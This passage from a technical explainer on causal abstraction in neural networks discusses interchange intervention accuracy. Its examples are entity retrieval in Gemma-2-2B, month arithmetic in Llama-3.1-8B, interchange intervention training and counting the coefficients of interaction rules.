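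The table compares versions of this model with Gemma-2-2B on lists of triples. The measure is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. The columns show which member of the triple the question asks for.

| High-level model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
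| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every entity equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full model, which averages 0.95, with the exact positional model, which averages 0.44. Much of this gap comes from requiring one exact position. When a bell curve replaces the exact position, the positional mechanism alone averages about 0.76, so the other two mechanisms account for the smaller part of the improvement.

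The combined model still leaves out how the mechanisms interact. The lexical contribution grows and the positional one shrinks when those two mechanisms point to nearby groups, while the lexical contribution shrinks when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to nearby groups. A formula that only adds contributions cannot represent this. Including the interaction could improve the average score by at most about 0.05, so it is reasonable to leave it out when predicting typical behaviour. But each distribution in the comparison is an average over 150 interventions, so the high score does not show how well the model predicts a single answer.

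Limiting the claim to part of the list also works for the positional model. Li and colleagues tested this model on lists of ten groups in Gemma-2-2B. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98% on inputs chosen by a classifier that uses the network's internal features. Most of these inputs are questions about the first three groups or the last one. Swaps between inputs about different groups should change the answer, so a component with no effect would fail the test.

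### Choosing between algorithms for months

A partly faithful causal model can still be clearly better than a rival. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama represents months on a circle, so it might move six steps around from August to February. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

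DAS found the starting month and the number of months to add with over 95% IIA just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and a subspace for the answer reached 100%. These scores show where the model combines the inputs, but they are consistent with both algorithms.

To test whether the model had already converted the sum to a month, Feucht and colleagues moved the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. For a sum of 14, the output should be 2, for February, if the model had converted it and 14 if it had not. The model gave the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also led to different outputs.

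Moving a sum the other way, from an addition prompt into a question about months, weekdays or hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Feucht and colleagues had learned the subspaces separately on each task, without training them for transfer between tasks. This makes the result harder to attribute to a learned map that joins unrelated directions, as happened in the experiments with an artificial carry variable.

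They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that seem to do much of the adding. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest of that MLP layer to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%.

The evidence favours ordinary addition over movement around the circle, but the explanation is incomplete. Some errors seem to arise when later layers turn 14 into February, a step Feucht and colleagues did not study. When the model gave the wrong month, moving its internal result into an addition prompt still produced the right sum 63% of the time. The extra 100 has only a tentative explanation, and the 28 neurons probably leave out some that matter for large numbers. The findings also come from one model and from questions that count forwards.

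### Training the network to fit

The last option is to change the network. In interchange intervention training, Geiger and colleagues use the high-level model's output after an intervention as the correct answer for the network. With the earlier notation, and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(L_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

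The output after a swap depends on both the base run and the source run, so training adjusts the weights upstream of the swap twice, once for each run.

If the loss is zero over all pairs, the high-level model with $V$ as its only intermediate variable is a constructive abstraction of the network. This can also be true when the loss is above zero, because the network can give the right answer while assigning it a probability below 1. But zero loss on a sample of pairs doesn't guarantee anything about other pairs.

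The guarantee also covers only the kinds of intervention that the loss includes. Geiger and colleagues trained models with several variables by adding a separate loss for each variable. The network with the extra term passes every single-variable test, so these losses would be zero for any value of $c$. The training has to include joint interventions to rule out such an interaction.

One of the tasks uses images of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. In the test images, certain digits appear in positions where they never appeared during training. The table gives results for an 18-layer image network.

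| Training method | Correct test answers | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

Extra data did almost as well here, but not on a language task with BERT, where it led to perfect answers but very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Interchange intervention training brought both task accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Training a network to give the right answers may therefore produce the intended structure in one case but not in another.

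A successful result shows that the architecture can carry out the algorithm. It gives little evidence about a network with the same architecture that did not receive this training, as the 20.6% for standard training illustrates. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) also notes that the researcher supplies the causal structure in this kind of training. The method is useful to someone who can use the newly trained network, but it cannot repair an explanation of an existing network.

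### When more detail stops explaining

The trivial model, which has no internal detail, and the full network are both perfectly faithful. The strength measure penalises the trivial model, since inputs assigned to it do not count as explained, but it does not penalise extra variables, rules or groups. If every input had its own group, strength would be 100%, but no swap between different inputs would count towards the score.

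For interactions, we can count how much a rule has to store. Suppose the output depends on $k$ variables that are each 0 or 1. A rule with every possible interaction is

$$y = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\}} \beta_S \prod_{i \in S} V_i$$

A rule that includes every interaction among $k$ two-valued variables has $2^k$ coefficients, one for each combination of values. It can reproduce any table of outputs, so it only restates the table. If we leave out one combination when we fit the rule, it gives no prediction for that combination.

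A rule with only single effects and pairwise interactions has far fewer coefficients than the full rule. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, each either intact or replaced on a given sentence pair, it has 352 instead of 67,108,864. After fitting it to the single and pairwise replacements, we can use it to predict the effect of replacing three heads, and the prediction may be wrong. The combined model for retrieving entities also gives predictions that may be wrong for combinations outside the fitted data. With 20 groups it has 44 fitted numbers, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it on combinations of positions that they had not used for fitting.
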